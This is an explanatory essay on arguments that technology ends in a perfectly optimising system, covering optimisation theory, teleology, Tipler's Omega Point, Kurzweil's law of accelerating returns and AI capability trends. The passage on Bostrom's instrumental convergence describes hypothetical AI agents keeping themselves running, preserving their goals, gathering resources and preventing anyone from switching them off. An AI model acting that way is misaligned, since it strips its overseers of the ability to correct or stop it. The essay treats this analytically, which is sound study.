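# Arguments that technology ends in a perfectly optimising system

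## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Some writers on technology hold that progress leads to a final condition in which one system, whether a machine, an economy or a whole civilisation, arranges everything within its reach in the best possible way. The idea appears in theology, physics, economics and writing about artificial intelligence (AI). Its adherents disagree about what the final system would be and what would create it, but they agree that progress has an end state, a condition it reaches or approaches and does not leave, and that this state includes something close to perfect optimisation.

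The claim is made either as a forecast that technology must end in a perfectly optimising system or as a value judgement that it ought to.

Whether technology will reach a particular end state is a separate question from whether that end state would be good. If firms that cut every avoidable cost always drive out firms that don't, an economy might end in complete efficiency, with no holidays, no slack and nobody who enjoys living in it. A forecast of that outcome would be right, even though the outcome would be bad. Most people would call a world without infectious disease a good place for medicine to end, yet wars, budgets or new pathogens could keep medicine from ever getting there.

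There is little point in urging people to prevent an inevitable outcome, but the outcome can still be good or bad. Most people count death as a misfortune even though nobody can avoid it.

### Best by what measure?

An optimiser is a system that selects, from the options available to it, those that score highest on some objective. A perfect optimiser always selects the best available option. Engineers define "objective" exactly. In *Engineering Design Optimization*, Martins and Ning describe optimisation as finding the best possible solution by changing the variables that one controls, often within constraints. The objective function gives every possible design a single number, which is needed to define which design is best.

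A courier can take route A, which takes 50 minutes and costs 12 pounds, or route B, which takes 70 minutes and costs 7 pounds. A is perfect if the objective is to save time, and B is perfect if it is to save money. The courier can also combine the two objectives by putting a price of *w* pounds on each minute, so that A has a total cost of 12 + 50*w* and B a total cost of 7 + 70*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is 0.25, or 15 pounds an hour. A courier who values time at more than that should take A, and one who values it at less should take B. No fact about roads, vans or fuel determines which courier is right. The perfect choice also depends on constraints. If a customer insists on delivery within the hour, B is ruled out, and A becomes perfect even for a courier who cares only about money.

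Better technology does not remove the need to choose an objective. Suppose that engineers open a route C, which takes 45 minutes and costs 6 pounds. It beats both of the others at any value of *w*. Everyone who cares only about time and money welcomes such gains, which may be why "more optimised" can sound like a neutral description. But once the engineers have used up these gains, every faster route costs more, and they must again choose an objective. Martins and Ning note that optimising for several objectives at once yields a range of designs, each with a different trade-off, rather than a single design.

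Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that intelligent agents would widely pursue "technological perfection" only if it is judged within a particular social setting and by the final values of a specified agent. Mechanised looms, for example, made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who expected to lose their livelihoods may have had good reasons to oppose them.

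Perfect optimisation also does not guarantee a result that anyone likes. In an example from Martins and Ning, a program is set to find the lightest possible structure, but no minimum thickness is specified. The program returns a negative thickness, because that gives a negative weight, and a more powerful optimiser would reach the same absurd answer faster.

Choosing the objective after seeing the outcome also makes the claim trivially true. *Defining optimization* includes among its difficult cases that someone can describe any system as optimising for exactly what it did. By this standard, a landslide is a perfect optimiser for leaving every rock where it came to rest. An argument for an end state has content only if its author names the objective in advance.

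### Three reasons to expect an end

A process might reach the maximum of a fixed objective because it has a purpose, because competition eliminates everything that scores lower, or because its dynamics contain an attractor. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many different starting points.

Only the appeal to purpose is teleological in the strict sense. Teleology explains a process by the end it serves or heads for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) distinguishes two ancient versions. Plato described a divine craftsman who modelled the world on an external, eternal good. Aristotle placed the goal inside the living thing, as a principle that directs its development.

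In *The Idea of Teleology*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1992) distinguished a goal from an endpoint. A fertilised egg develops towards an adult by following instructions it already contains. A river flows into the sea and a dropped stone hits the ground, but neither has a goal. Mayr's test is whether the process is steered by a program, meaning coded information that exists before the process starts. This answers the old worry that a future goal would have to act backwards in time, because the program contains the goal from the beginning. By the same test, anyone who thinks that history as a whole has a purpose has to identify its program. Mayr held that research after Darwin had produced evidence against any such program, and that the course of evolution was far too irregular to fit one. A religious believer can coherently reply that the plan lies in the mind of God, but the forecast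 then depends on the theology.

People build technology to serve their purposes, but millions of separate purposes do not add up to a single purpose for the whole process.

Selection pressure is the tendency of variants that survive or grow better to become more common. It can produce superb designs without a designer or a purpose. Mayr accepted that natural selection is an optimisation process but denied that it has a definite goal. It works on the individuals of one generation at a time, it often leads to extinction, and the traits it favours keep changing, so evolution repeatedly changes direction. Thick fur, for example, is an advantage in an ice age but a handicap once the climate warms. Anyone who argues from competition to a single final state therefore has to show that the standard of success stays the same.

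Not everyone accepts Mayr's vocabulary. Ayala (1970) argued in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* that biology needs teleological explanation, even though natural selection is a mechanical process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dispute over whether Darwin's own explanations are teleological continues, although most parties agree that his theory did away with Plato's external teleology. The dispute matters less for claims about an end state than it might seem, because even though eyes may well exist because they let animals see, it does not follow that evolution as a whole is heading toward an end state.

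*The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting conditions, the basin of attraction, towards a small set of target conditions, and that keeps doing so when disturbed. An attractor of this kind requires neither a purpose nor rivals. A ball in a valley is an optimising system, since it rolls back to the bottom after a push. So is a team of builders with a blueprint, who will replace a wall that someone knocks down overnight. A satellite is not, because it doesn't tend to return to its old orbit after a nudge.

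The essay's worked example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. The program starts from a guess *x*, computes the slope of the function (*x*² − 2)², takes a small step downhill and repeats. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414. The result depends on the starting number, although the essay treats the system as having one target that it reaches from any start. The function has a second lowest point at −1.414, and a first guess of −1 leads there. A first guess of 0 never changes, because the slope at 0 is zero. From a first guess of 30, with the essay's step size of 0.001, each step overshoots by more than the one before, and the guesses grow without limit. The essay itself stresses that every basin of attraction has an edge, and this is true even for a rule this simple.

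Selection can create an attractor when competition pushes a population towards a fixed point and holds it there. Some attractors involve no selection, such as the valley floor where a rolling ball comes to rest. Competition can also continue for ever without the population settling at any point.

### Intelligence, goals and values

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis challenges a popular argument for a single end state, which is that minds will improve and sufficiently good minds will agree on what to do. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine could be superb at all of these and use them only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

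The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, supports the idea with a thought experiment. If rich aliens paid us a fortune for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. The reasoning is the same with or without the payment, so a machine whose goal was paperclips could do it too. Yudkowsky contrasts this with "inevitablist" theses, such as the belief that any AI built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, find it stupid and come to value all sapient life.

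Armstrong defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* but acknowledges that it is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, since an agent that wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and goals so complicated that just consulting them would cripple the agent. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

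Some philosophers will object that anyone who fully understands what is right must also be motivated to do it. Yudkowsky concedes that the thesis contradicts the strongest version of this view. Bostrom replies that a system could reason flawlessly about means and ends while lacking whatever faculty moral understanding requires. His reply defends the thesis partly by narrowing the meaning of "intelligence", but the narrow sense is the relevant one for forecasting what a powerful system would do.

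The thesis is about which agents are possible. If it is true, greater intelligence does not by itself imply better goals. But it does not show that the goals of real systems will be random, or refute claims about which goals they tend to have, because selection or deliberate design could still heavily favour a few goals. Armstrong also mentions authors who believe that certain moralities are attractors.

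Instrumental convergence, by contrast, is Bostrom's claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means: staying in operation, keeping their goals intact, thinking better, improving their technology and acquiring resources. A machine that computes digits of pi and a machine that counts sand would both do better with more electricity, more processors and nobody able to switch them off. Even a modest goal may lead an agent to keep acquiring resources. A machine that maximises expected utility (the average score of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability) might make the 32 paperclips it was built to make and then gather resources to check the count again and again, so long as nothing else scored higher. Bostrom qualifies the claim by noting that improving technology uses resources, and that the presence of rivals of similar power changes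 which actions benefit an agent.

Systems can converge on means without converging on ends. The two machines might behave alike for centuries, building power stations and computers, and still have completely different purposes for the computers.

The last idea concerns the step from a forecast to a value judgement. David Hume observed in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morality pass without warning from what is to what ought to be. Pigden's *Hume on Is and Ought* gives the famous form of the point, that you cannot deduce an "ought" from an "is". Yudkowsky illustrates it with the weather. The fact that the sun is shining does not imply that I ought to go outside, unless I add that it is better to be warm than cold. In the courier example, "Firms that use route B will drive out the rest" is a forecast. To conclude from it that firms ought to use route B, we need a further premise,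 perhaps that cheap delivery matters more than fast delivery. That premise may be true, but someone has to state and defend it.

### Five questions

An argument for a perfect end state can fail on any of five questions. The first four are about whether that state must come, and the fifth is about whether anyone should want it.

1. What drives the process? The answer may be a purpose, competition, a physical tendency or the choices of particular people. A rising curve is not an answer, since it records what has happened and leaves open why.

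2. Does the driver persist? Competition, for example, can abolish itself. If one competitor wins outright, it becomes what Bostrom calls a singleton, an agent with no significant rival, and an arms race no longer gives it a reason to develop anything. A forecast that holds only while its driver lasts is a prediction in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, whereas an unconditional forecast of history's course is what he called prophecy.

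3. Is there a limit? The series 1, 2, 3 and so on grows for ever and has no end state. The series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on approaches 1. A score that never falls and cannot pass a ceiling must level off, but it may do so well short of the ceiling, as the series 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 does at 1/2. And a score can settle while the arrangement behind it keeps changing: a courier who values an hour at exactly 15 pounds can alternate between routes A and B for ever and choose perfectly every day.

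4. Is there only one? A process with several attractors may show path dependence, which means that early and often accidental events decide the outcome. The program that looks for the square root of 2 ends at 1.414 or −1.414 according to its first guess. If technology resembles it in this respect, "technology will reach an end state" may be true while "technology will reach this end state" is false.

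5. Is it good? The answer requires a premise about value, and nothing in the answers to the other four questions can supply it. It also requires saying for whom the end state is good, since the owner of a mechanised loom and a handloom weaver could agree on every fact about the loom's output and still rank the outcome differently.

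## The Omega Point and infinite computation at the end of the universe

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, gave the name Omega Point to the goal he thought evolution was carrying the human mind towards. The Jesuits forbade him to publish his philosophical work, and his main account of the idea, *The Phenomenon of Man*, came out only in 1955, the year he died. In the book, matter gives rise to life and life to thought. Thinking beings cover the Earth with a layer that Teilhard called the noosphere, by analogy with the biosphere. Because the Earth is round and finite, they can't spread out for ever, so they crowd together, communicate more and more, and finally merge into a single mind.

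Teilhard thought that ordinary energy could not carry evolution to the Omega Point. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of an isolated system never decreases, and stores of useful energy run down. He proposed a second, psychic energy, present in all matter, which becomes more concentrated with time and pushes evolution towards greater complexity and consciousness. This is teleology in the strict sense, with psychic energy in place of the program that Mayr's test requires.

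In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler borrows the name Omega Point from Teilhard but calls his mechanism completely wrong. Tipler argues that the conservation of energy leaves no room for an undiscovered energy that matters to biology. In Teilhard's defence, he adds that most French biologists of the time also rejected Darwinism. Teilhard's other reason for believing in an Omega Point was that progress could not satisfy us if death destroyed everything in the end, which is a reason to hope for an Omega Point but not evidence that there will be one.

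### Dyson's cooling universe

Tipler's method came from a fellow physicist, Freeman Dyson, who tried to calculate what life would have to do to survive for ever. In *Time without end* (1979), Dyson considered an open universe, which is infinite in extent and keeps expanding and cooling for ever. He concluded that life should slow down as the universe cools.

In his scheme, as Tipler sums it up, the rate of thinking is proportional to the temperature *T*, and the rate of energy use to *T*². The energy needed for one thought is therefore proportional to *T* and falls as the universe gets colder. Suppose that life keeps *T* equal to 1/*t*, where *t* is the time, starting at 1, and ignore the problem of getting rid of waste heat. The number of thoughts up to time *t* is the integral of 1/*t*, which is ln *t* and grows without limit. The energy used is the integral of 1/*t*², which is 1 − 1/*t*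 and never reaches 1, so a finite store of energy is enough for infinitely many thoughts.

Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argued that no finite system can perform infinitely many computations with finite energy. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) gives part of their reason: sophisticated information processing has to erase old information, which uses energy. Erasure takes less energy at lower temperatures, so the dispute is over whether a finite system can keep reducing the energy it uses per operation forever. Dyson replied that life might work as an analogue computer, which stores information in continuously varying quantities, and so avoid an objection that applies to digital computers. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* describes an argument by the cosmologists John Barrow and Sigbjørn Hervik that even slight unevenness in the universe's expansion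 could supply enough gravitational energy to run an information processor for an arbitrarily long time.

Tipler objected instead that in a universe that expands for ever, the parts of a growing mind would drift too far apart to hold together or exchange messages. He therefore turned to a universe that collapses.

### Infinitely many thoughts before the end

Tipler defined life as information processing that natural selection preserves. He and Barrow had accepted in 1986 that this definition makes cars alive. He counted life as lasting forever only if it processed an infinite amount of information and its memory grew without limit. The condition on memory rules out mere repetition. A machine that follows fixed rules and has ten bits of memory has only 1,024 possible states, so within 1,024 steps it must return to an earlier state and then repeat the same loop forever.

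Tipler placed this life in a closed universe, which has a finite volume but no edge, just as the surface of a ball has a finite area but no edge. In the models he used, a closed universe expands and then collapses to a final singularity, where density and temperature become infinite. Dyson had dismissed this case because everything in it would fry, but Tipler saw the collapse as a source of power.

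Life must first spread through the whole universe by around the time of greatest expansion, perhaps a billion billion years from now, a stage that resembles Ray Kurzweil's universe saturated with computation. It then draws energy from the collapse, which seldom happens at the same rate in every direction. If the universe shrinks faster along one axis, radiation along that axis becomes hotter than radiation along the others, and an engine can run on the difference, as a steam engine runs on the difference between its boiler and its surroundings. The supply has no limit, because the gravitational energy of the collapsing universe falls towards minus infinity. Life needs this unlimited supply because, as *Universe creation on a computer* also points out, processing infinitely many bits at ever higher temperatures takes infinite energy. Tipler's scheme therefore uses infinite energy in a finite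 time, whereas Dyson's uses finite energy over infinite time.

All parts of life must also be able to keep communicating with each other. In most collapsing universes, event horizons form, boundaries beyond which light can no longer reach an observer before the end. A mind with a horizon running through it would break up. Tipler's solution adapts an idea from the physicist Charles Misner. If the universe shrinks about 70-fold along one axis while the other two stay the same, light has time to travel all the way round in that direction. Life then makes the universe shrink by the same factor along the second axis and the third, which leaves it with 1/343,000 of its earlier volume, and starts again. An unguided universe would almost never follow this sequence. But the collapse is chaotic, so tiny pushes can have enormous effects, and Tipler thinks life could steer it. If life repeats the cycle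 infinitely often, no horizons remain, and every possible history ends at the same boundary point, called the Omega Point.

Infinitely many steps can fit into a finite time if they get shorter fast enough. Suppose a computer takes 1/2 of a second for its first step, 1/4 for its second, 1/8 for its third, and so on. After *n* steps, 1 − 1/2ⁿ seconds have passed. The computer completes every step before one full second has passed, and there is no last step. A mind that measured time by its own thoughts would never experience an end.

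All but the first 143 of the infinitely many steps, however, are shorter than the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, below which physicists have no tested theory. Tipler accepts the equivalent for his own scheme. He told the science writer John Horgan (2024), in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, that life will do nearly all of its computing after the universe has shrunk below the Planck length, the corresponding distance. He believes that an existing theory of quantum gravity works there, but nobody has tested it at that scale.

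At the Omega Point, life would know everything about the universe and control all its matter and energy. Tipler calls the Omega Point God, and he argues from game theory and economics that it would want to resurrect the dead as computer emulations. He also told Horgan that he does not worry about AIs exterminating humanity. He expects them to know that they can resurrect us, and he thinks anyone who can resurrect a person they have killed has a moral duty to do so. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, an AI could know all this and still have no motivation to resurrect us.

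### What Tipler predicted and what others measured

In *The Omega Point as Eschaton* (1989), Tipler called his model falsifiable and offered four testable predictions. His 1994 book has six. The table compares the book's clearest claims with later measurements. Particle masses are in gigaelectronvolts (GeV), and the Hubble constant, the universe's present rate of expansion, is in kilometres per second per megaparsec.

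| Tipler's prediction | Measurement |
|---|---|
| The universe is closed and will recollapse | The expansion is accelerating (discovered in 1998) |
| Higgs particle: 220 ± 20 GeV | About 125 GeV (discovered in 2012) |
| Top quark: 185 ± 20 GeV | About 173 GeV |
| Hubble constant: 45 or less | About 67 to 73 |

Tipler worked out the Higgs figure from what life will need as the universe collapses. Heat will destroy every molecule, so life must first move its information into another medium, and he proposed waves that fill the whole universe. To set them up, light has to circle the universe several times, so life must slow the collapse by manipulating the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. Life has the best chance of doing this if the Higgs particle is as heavy as possible, so Tipler chose the largest mass at which the equations of particle physics remain stable. The true mass is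 lower than his figure by almost five times his margin of error. The Big Questions' *This Particular God, at Least, Appears to Be Dead* (2011) concluded that Tipler's theory appeared to be wrong before physicists announced the particle's discovery.

Tipler's prediction of the top quark's mass did better. The astronomer Donald York (1995), in a review of the book, reported that two groups at Fermilab had confirmed the value. The success was modest because, by Tipler's account, other experiments had narrowed the mass to between about 110 and 200 GeV by late 1992, and his range covered roughly two fifths of that interval. He also predicted the pattern of slight temperature variations in the radiation left over from the early universe, but he acknowledged that the rival theory of cosmic inflation predicts the same pattern.

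The recollapse was doubtful from the start. Science Musings (1994) noted that there was no convincing observational evidence for it. The 1998 discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating then made endless expansion the natural forecast, since dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, looks like a constant push. A constant push also causes problems for Dyson's scheme. Distant galaxies become permanently unreachable, and the temperature never falls below a tiny fixed value, so the energy needed for each thought eventually stops decreasing.

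### Can life stop the acceleration?

Tipler admitted to Horgan that most of his predictions were wrong, and blamed this on having expected the acceleration to come while the universe was contracting. But he kept the theory. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) accepts that the theory would be false if the acceleration lasted for ever, but argues that intelligent life will stop it. He says the universe accelerates because it contains more matter than antimatter. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7 per cent of the energy in the hydrogen's mass, but he predicts that future civilisations will learn to release all of it. By burning matter for fuel, he argues, they will cancel the acceleration and bring on the collapse.

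No civilisation could do this alone, because the matter has to disappear everywhere and the accelerating expansion puts everything beyond about 10 billion light years out of reach. Tipler concludes that other intelligent species must exist, roughly one in each region of that size, and that all of them will do the same thing without having met. Yet in the same paper he cites an estimate by Ayala that intelligence has less than one chance in 10^1,000,000 of evolving on an Earthlike planet that already has one-celled life. Tipler claims that intelligence must appear despite these odds because the laws of physics require it. He told Horgan that his own apparatus has picked up the signal he expects in the background radiation. He also proposes tests of the particle physics behind his repair, but no test now can show what unknown beings will do billions of years from now.

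Recent work on dark energy has reopened the question of whether the universe could recollapse. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument team, which maps galaxies to trace the history of the expansion, reported hints that dark energy is weakening. If so, today's acceleration might not last for ever, but weaker dark energy would still push the universe apart. Even if dark energy disappeared, the expansion would stop only if the universe were closed. The expansion could also stop if dark energy began to pull instead, but no measurement of the past expansion can establish by itself that this will happen. Even if the universe did recollapse, Tipler would still need life to survive until then and steer the collapse, and the Higgs particle would still have the wrong mass for his theory.

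### The assumption that life survives

In 1994 Tipler assumed, without claiming to show, that life will last to the end of time, and worked out the consequences. He made this assumption because every alternative ends in the extinction of everything we care about, and because in physics, he argued, a beautiful postulate is more likely to be true than an ugly one. Like Teilhard, he infers what is from what ought to be, the reverse of the inference Hume complained of. Physicists do sometimes prefer beautiful equations, but they prefer them for their simplicity or symmetry, not because they would like the equations to be true, which is what makes Tipler's postulate beautiful.

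Tipler later claimed to have proved, in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe* (2001) and again in *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (2007), that the known laws of physics are mutually consistent only if life is present arbitrarily close to the final singularity. The argument begins with black holes, which slowly evaporate. Complete evaporation would destroy information in a way that quantum mechanics forbids, so the universe must collapse before any black hole evaporates completely. Event horizons near the end would force the universe's entropy down to zero, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids, so there can be no horizons. A collapse without horizons is infinitely improbable unless life steers it.

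Tipler reports that many physicists, including the astronomer Martin Rees, do not accept that complete evaporation would violate quantum mechanics. Ellis and Coule challenged the entropy argument. They argued that the amount of information a closed universe can hold must shrink to zero along with its size, which would rule out an infinite mind. Tipler replies in *Genesis* that their formula applies only to part of a universe, and that applying it to the whole would violate the second law.

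Even if every inference is valid, the proof shows only that either life will survive to the end of time and steer the universe, or one of the laws of physics fails in the last moments of a collapse, under conditions nobody has observed. The second is much easier to believe, since Newton's laws also failed once physicists looked far enough outside the range they had tested.

Tipler also sees purpose in quantum mechanics, because its equations determine the past from the future just as they determine the future from the past. But the equations would still work in both directions if all life died out next week. They relate earlier and later states without making any state a goal.

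Tipler wrote in 1994 that he did not yet believe his own theory, because nothing had confirmed it. He had also said what evidence would count against it, and within twenty years astronomers and particle physicists had found some of that evidence. Teilhard's psychic energy could not be tested in this way, because it made no difference to any measurement. The failed predictions remove most of the reason for taking Tipler's route to endless computation seriously, though they do not prove that life will die out or that no other route exists. The later repair to the theory does little to restore that reason, because it relies on civilisations that nobody has detected.

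## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who works on AI at Google, also expects intelligence to fill the universe, but he bases his argument on the history of technology and does not assume that the universe will collapse. According to his law of accelerating returns, technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps people build the next. He expects humans to merge with their machines by about 2045, an event he calls the Singularity. He then expects the merged civilisation to turn ordinary matter into computers.

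### From S-curves to a saturated universe

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, describes how a new technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then hardly at all as it nears its limits, so a graph of its performance is S-shaped. When engineers have nearly exhausted one method, they turn to another, which starts a new S-curve at a higher level of performance. Computers have run on electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits in turn. Each method has its own S-curve, but the amount of computing a dollar buys kept growing exponentially across all five. Kurzweil expected the shrinking of transistors on flat chips to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

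Kurzweil explains the exponential growth of computing with a short model, in which *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers and *V* is the computing power that a fixed sum buys. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. *W* therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which makes its growth exponential. He then adds *N*, the amount spent on computing, and assumes that *N* also grows exponentially and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *N* times *V*. The percentage growth rate of *W* is now proportional to *N*, so it rises exponentially too, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. As evidence, he reports that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

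Kurzweil extends the law beyond computers. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, divides the history of the universe into six stages, each of which uses the information processing of the one before. Atoms stored information first, then DNA, then brains, then human technology. In the fifth epoch, technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy to provide "an optimal level of computation". Kurzweil calls this the ultimate destiny of the universe. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) calls the product computronium, which is matter organised at the greatest possible density of computation.

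Kurzweil's candidate for a perfect system is the universe saturated with intelligence in his sixth epoch, not the Singularity. Like Teilhard's Omega Point, this saturated universe completes a process that began with the first matter. Kurzweil says repeatedly that growth rates will stay finite, and that "Singularity" is a metaphor for a change too large for unenhanced humans to follow.

### Why early growth cannot reveal the ceiling

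Everyone in this dispute accepts that exponential growth in a finite world must stop, but it is hard to tell from the curve when it will. The simplest S-curve is the logistic, in which growth is proportional both to the size already reached and to the fraction of the ceiling that remains. The table compares exponential growth that starts at 1 and has a rate of 0.5 a year with two logistic curves that start at the same value and grow at almost the same rate at first.

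| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20.1 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| 10 | 148 | 146 | 129 |
| 20 | 22,026 | 6,878 | 957 |

In year 6 the three values are within 2 per cent of each other, and ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. By year 20 the exponential is 23 times the lowest curve. Someone with only the first six years of data could fit any of the three curves almost equally well, and choosing the exponential would mean assuming there is no ceiling nearby.

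In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis gives the general rule that an exponential runs 15 per cent above its S-curve only when the S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling. The last column is roughly at that point in year 10. With earlier data, he and a colleague found that an estimate of the ceiling can be wrong by up to 75 per cent in either direction, at 90 per cent confidence.

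Even Modis's 75 per cent margin of error may be too small. He fits one S-curve to the world's population since the time of Christ and gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, in about the year 2700. When he fits another to the years from 1900 to 2009, the population levels off below 10 billion. Taking 75 per cent off the first estimate still leaves more than 400 billion. His margin assumes that growth follows a single S-curve throughout, which a forecaster with early data does not know.

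Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the point where growth becomes explosive. An exponential curve has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the graph's vertical scale changes. In his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil accepted that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but maintained that growth becomes explosive once a technology is powerful enough to transform society. This may well be right, but it is a claim about society and needs separate evidence.

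### Modis against Kurzweil

Modis argues that a chain of S-curves has a ceiling too. The discovery of the stable chemical elements came in four bursts over three centuries, and Italian railways spread in three waves. In both cases the successive S-curves added up to one large S-curve, which levelled off. Modis concludes that Kurzweil's chain of computing methods will also level off, probably at only about ten times the present level.

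In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil protests that he had made the point about single technologies himself, in five sections of his book. He says that his law concerns only basic measures of information technology, such as calculations per second per dollar, and that he never claimed every exponential lasts. He dismisses most of Modis's examples, which include car accidents, AIDS deaths and the economic output of the United States, because they are not information technologies. He also argues that physics allows computing to improve trillions of times over.

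Kurzweil is right that the end of one kind of chip does not end progress in computing. Modis's two historical examples show that chains of S-curves can level off, but not that this one is about to. Still, Kurzweil's reply narrows his earlier claims. In 2001 he applied the law to "all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process", and in 2005 he listed the size of the economy among the things that accelerate. If the law covers only the price of information processing, it no longer supports a single pattern running from the first atoms to the end of history. A trillion-fold improvement is also only about 40 doublings.

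Modis's own ceilings for internet use have proved too low. He announced that the internet rush was over for the time being. He said that use had stopped at 72 per cent of the population in the United States, would not rise much above 67 per cent in the European Union, and would reach a ceiling of 33 per cent in the rest of the world within ten years. The United States and the European Union hold about a tenth of the world's people, so these ceilings would leave well over half of humanity offline. In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that smartphones and social media connected a majority of the world's population.

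Modis had allowed for a second wave of growth in Africa, China and India once those places had the infrastructure. This makes his forecast more sensible but also harder to test, because growth past any predicted ceiling can be explained as the start of a new S-curve. Kurzweil's law has the same weakness, since a slowdown in any one technology can be read as a sign that the next is about to take over.

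### Milestones that crowd towards the present

Kurzweil's evidence for the longer history is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots the time between each event and the next against how long ago the event happened, with both scales logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. For example, he counts two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells, but only fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web.

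Both gaps are about half the age of the event that opens them. Life began about four billion years ago, and the personal computer was about 30 years old when Kurzweil published the chart. If every gap follows this pattern, milestones fall 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years before the chart is drawn, and so on, piling up without limit on the day it is drawn. On a chart drawn in 1900 with the same proportions, they would have piled up in 1900.

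People could produce such a pattern without any acceleration in history by remembering recent events in more detail. Modis raises this possibility himself. A friend told him that he should have listed Facebook, and he wondered whether anyone would have heard of it in a thousand years. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already asked in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2001) whether the trends came from connecting an arbitrary selection of milestones.

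Kurzweil answered in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that the trends become clearer as he adds more points, and he asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculating device of 1901 offered better value than those of 2001. This is a good answer for computers, because anyone can look up a machine's speed and price. Kurzweil defends the milestones by pointing out that fifteen separate lists show the same acceleration. Combining lists removes the quirks of individual authors, but not a bias towards the recent past that they all share. Modis, who gathered much of the data, adds that only twelve of his fifteen timelines were independent. One consisted of his own guesses, and another reached him without dates, so he supplied them.

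Modis also extrapolated the milestones. His exponential fit put the next ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and implied that by 2022 an event as important as the invention of the transistor would occur every six days. His logistic fit put the next milestone in 2033. Kurzweil's stated forecast is milder than the exponential fit and doesn't match the pattern in his own chart. He has the rate of such shifts doubling every ten years, which never produces an infinite rate.

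The American historian Henry Adams made a forecast of this kind long before computers existed. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling, and derived from this a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. In 1909 he extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen. Kurzweil has far better data, and Adams's error does not show that Kurzweil is wrong, but both men believed that they lived shortly before the curve turned vertical.

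### Does each advance make the next one easier?

The law depends on feedback, in which better tools make further progress easier. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) tested something close to this by comparing the growth of various technologies with the number of researchers working on them. It found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The pace of doubling had stayed steady because the industry kept hiring more people.

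This is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's model, in which extra resources speed up growth. If *N* stands for researchers, an 18-fold increase should make growth 18 times as fast and cut a doubling time of two years to about 40 days. It didn't, because each researcher achieved less than before. A defender of the law can answer that machines may soon do the research, and that their number could grow much faster than the number of human researchers. Growth would then speed up only if their number rose faster than ideas became harder to find.

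Kurzweil's own figures also suggest that the second level of growth has disappeared. In 2001 he published a formula for the computing power that $1,000 would buy. It implies a doubling time of about 14 months in 2001, falling to about 11 months by 2024, and an improvement of roughly 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. His 2024 book gives a doubling time of about 16 months and an improvement of about 11,200 times since 2005. That gain is still very large, and the S-curve has not flattened as Modis expected. But it is about a twentieth of what the formula implied, and it fits ordinary exponential growth.

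Measurements of AI systems offer Kurzweil more support. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they take skilled humans, and estimates the longest tasks that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time for this length of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months for the length of cyber tasks that models complete with an 80 per cent success rate. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into its Capabilities Index. It estimates that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Its September 2026 update shows a steady rise of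 14 points a year since September 2024.

One measure has accelerated markedly, while the other accelerated once and then followed a straight line. Neither contains any information about a final limit. METR warns in its latest tracker that its present tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. If the 16 hours doubled every four months for ten years, a model in 2036 could complete tasks that would take a person about two million years of continuous work. The trend may continue for some time, but the data don't show whether it will stop at tasks that take a month, at tasks that take a century, or not at all.

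### The limits of a perfect computer

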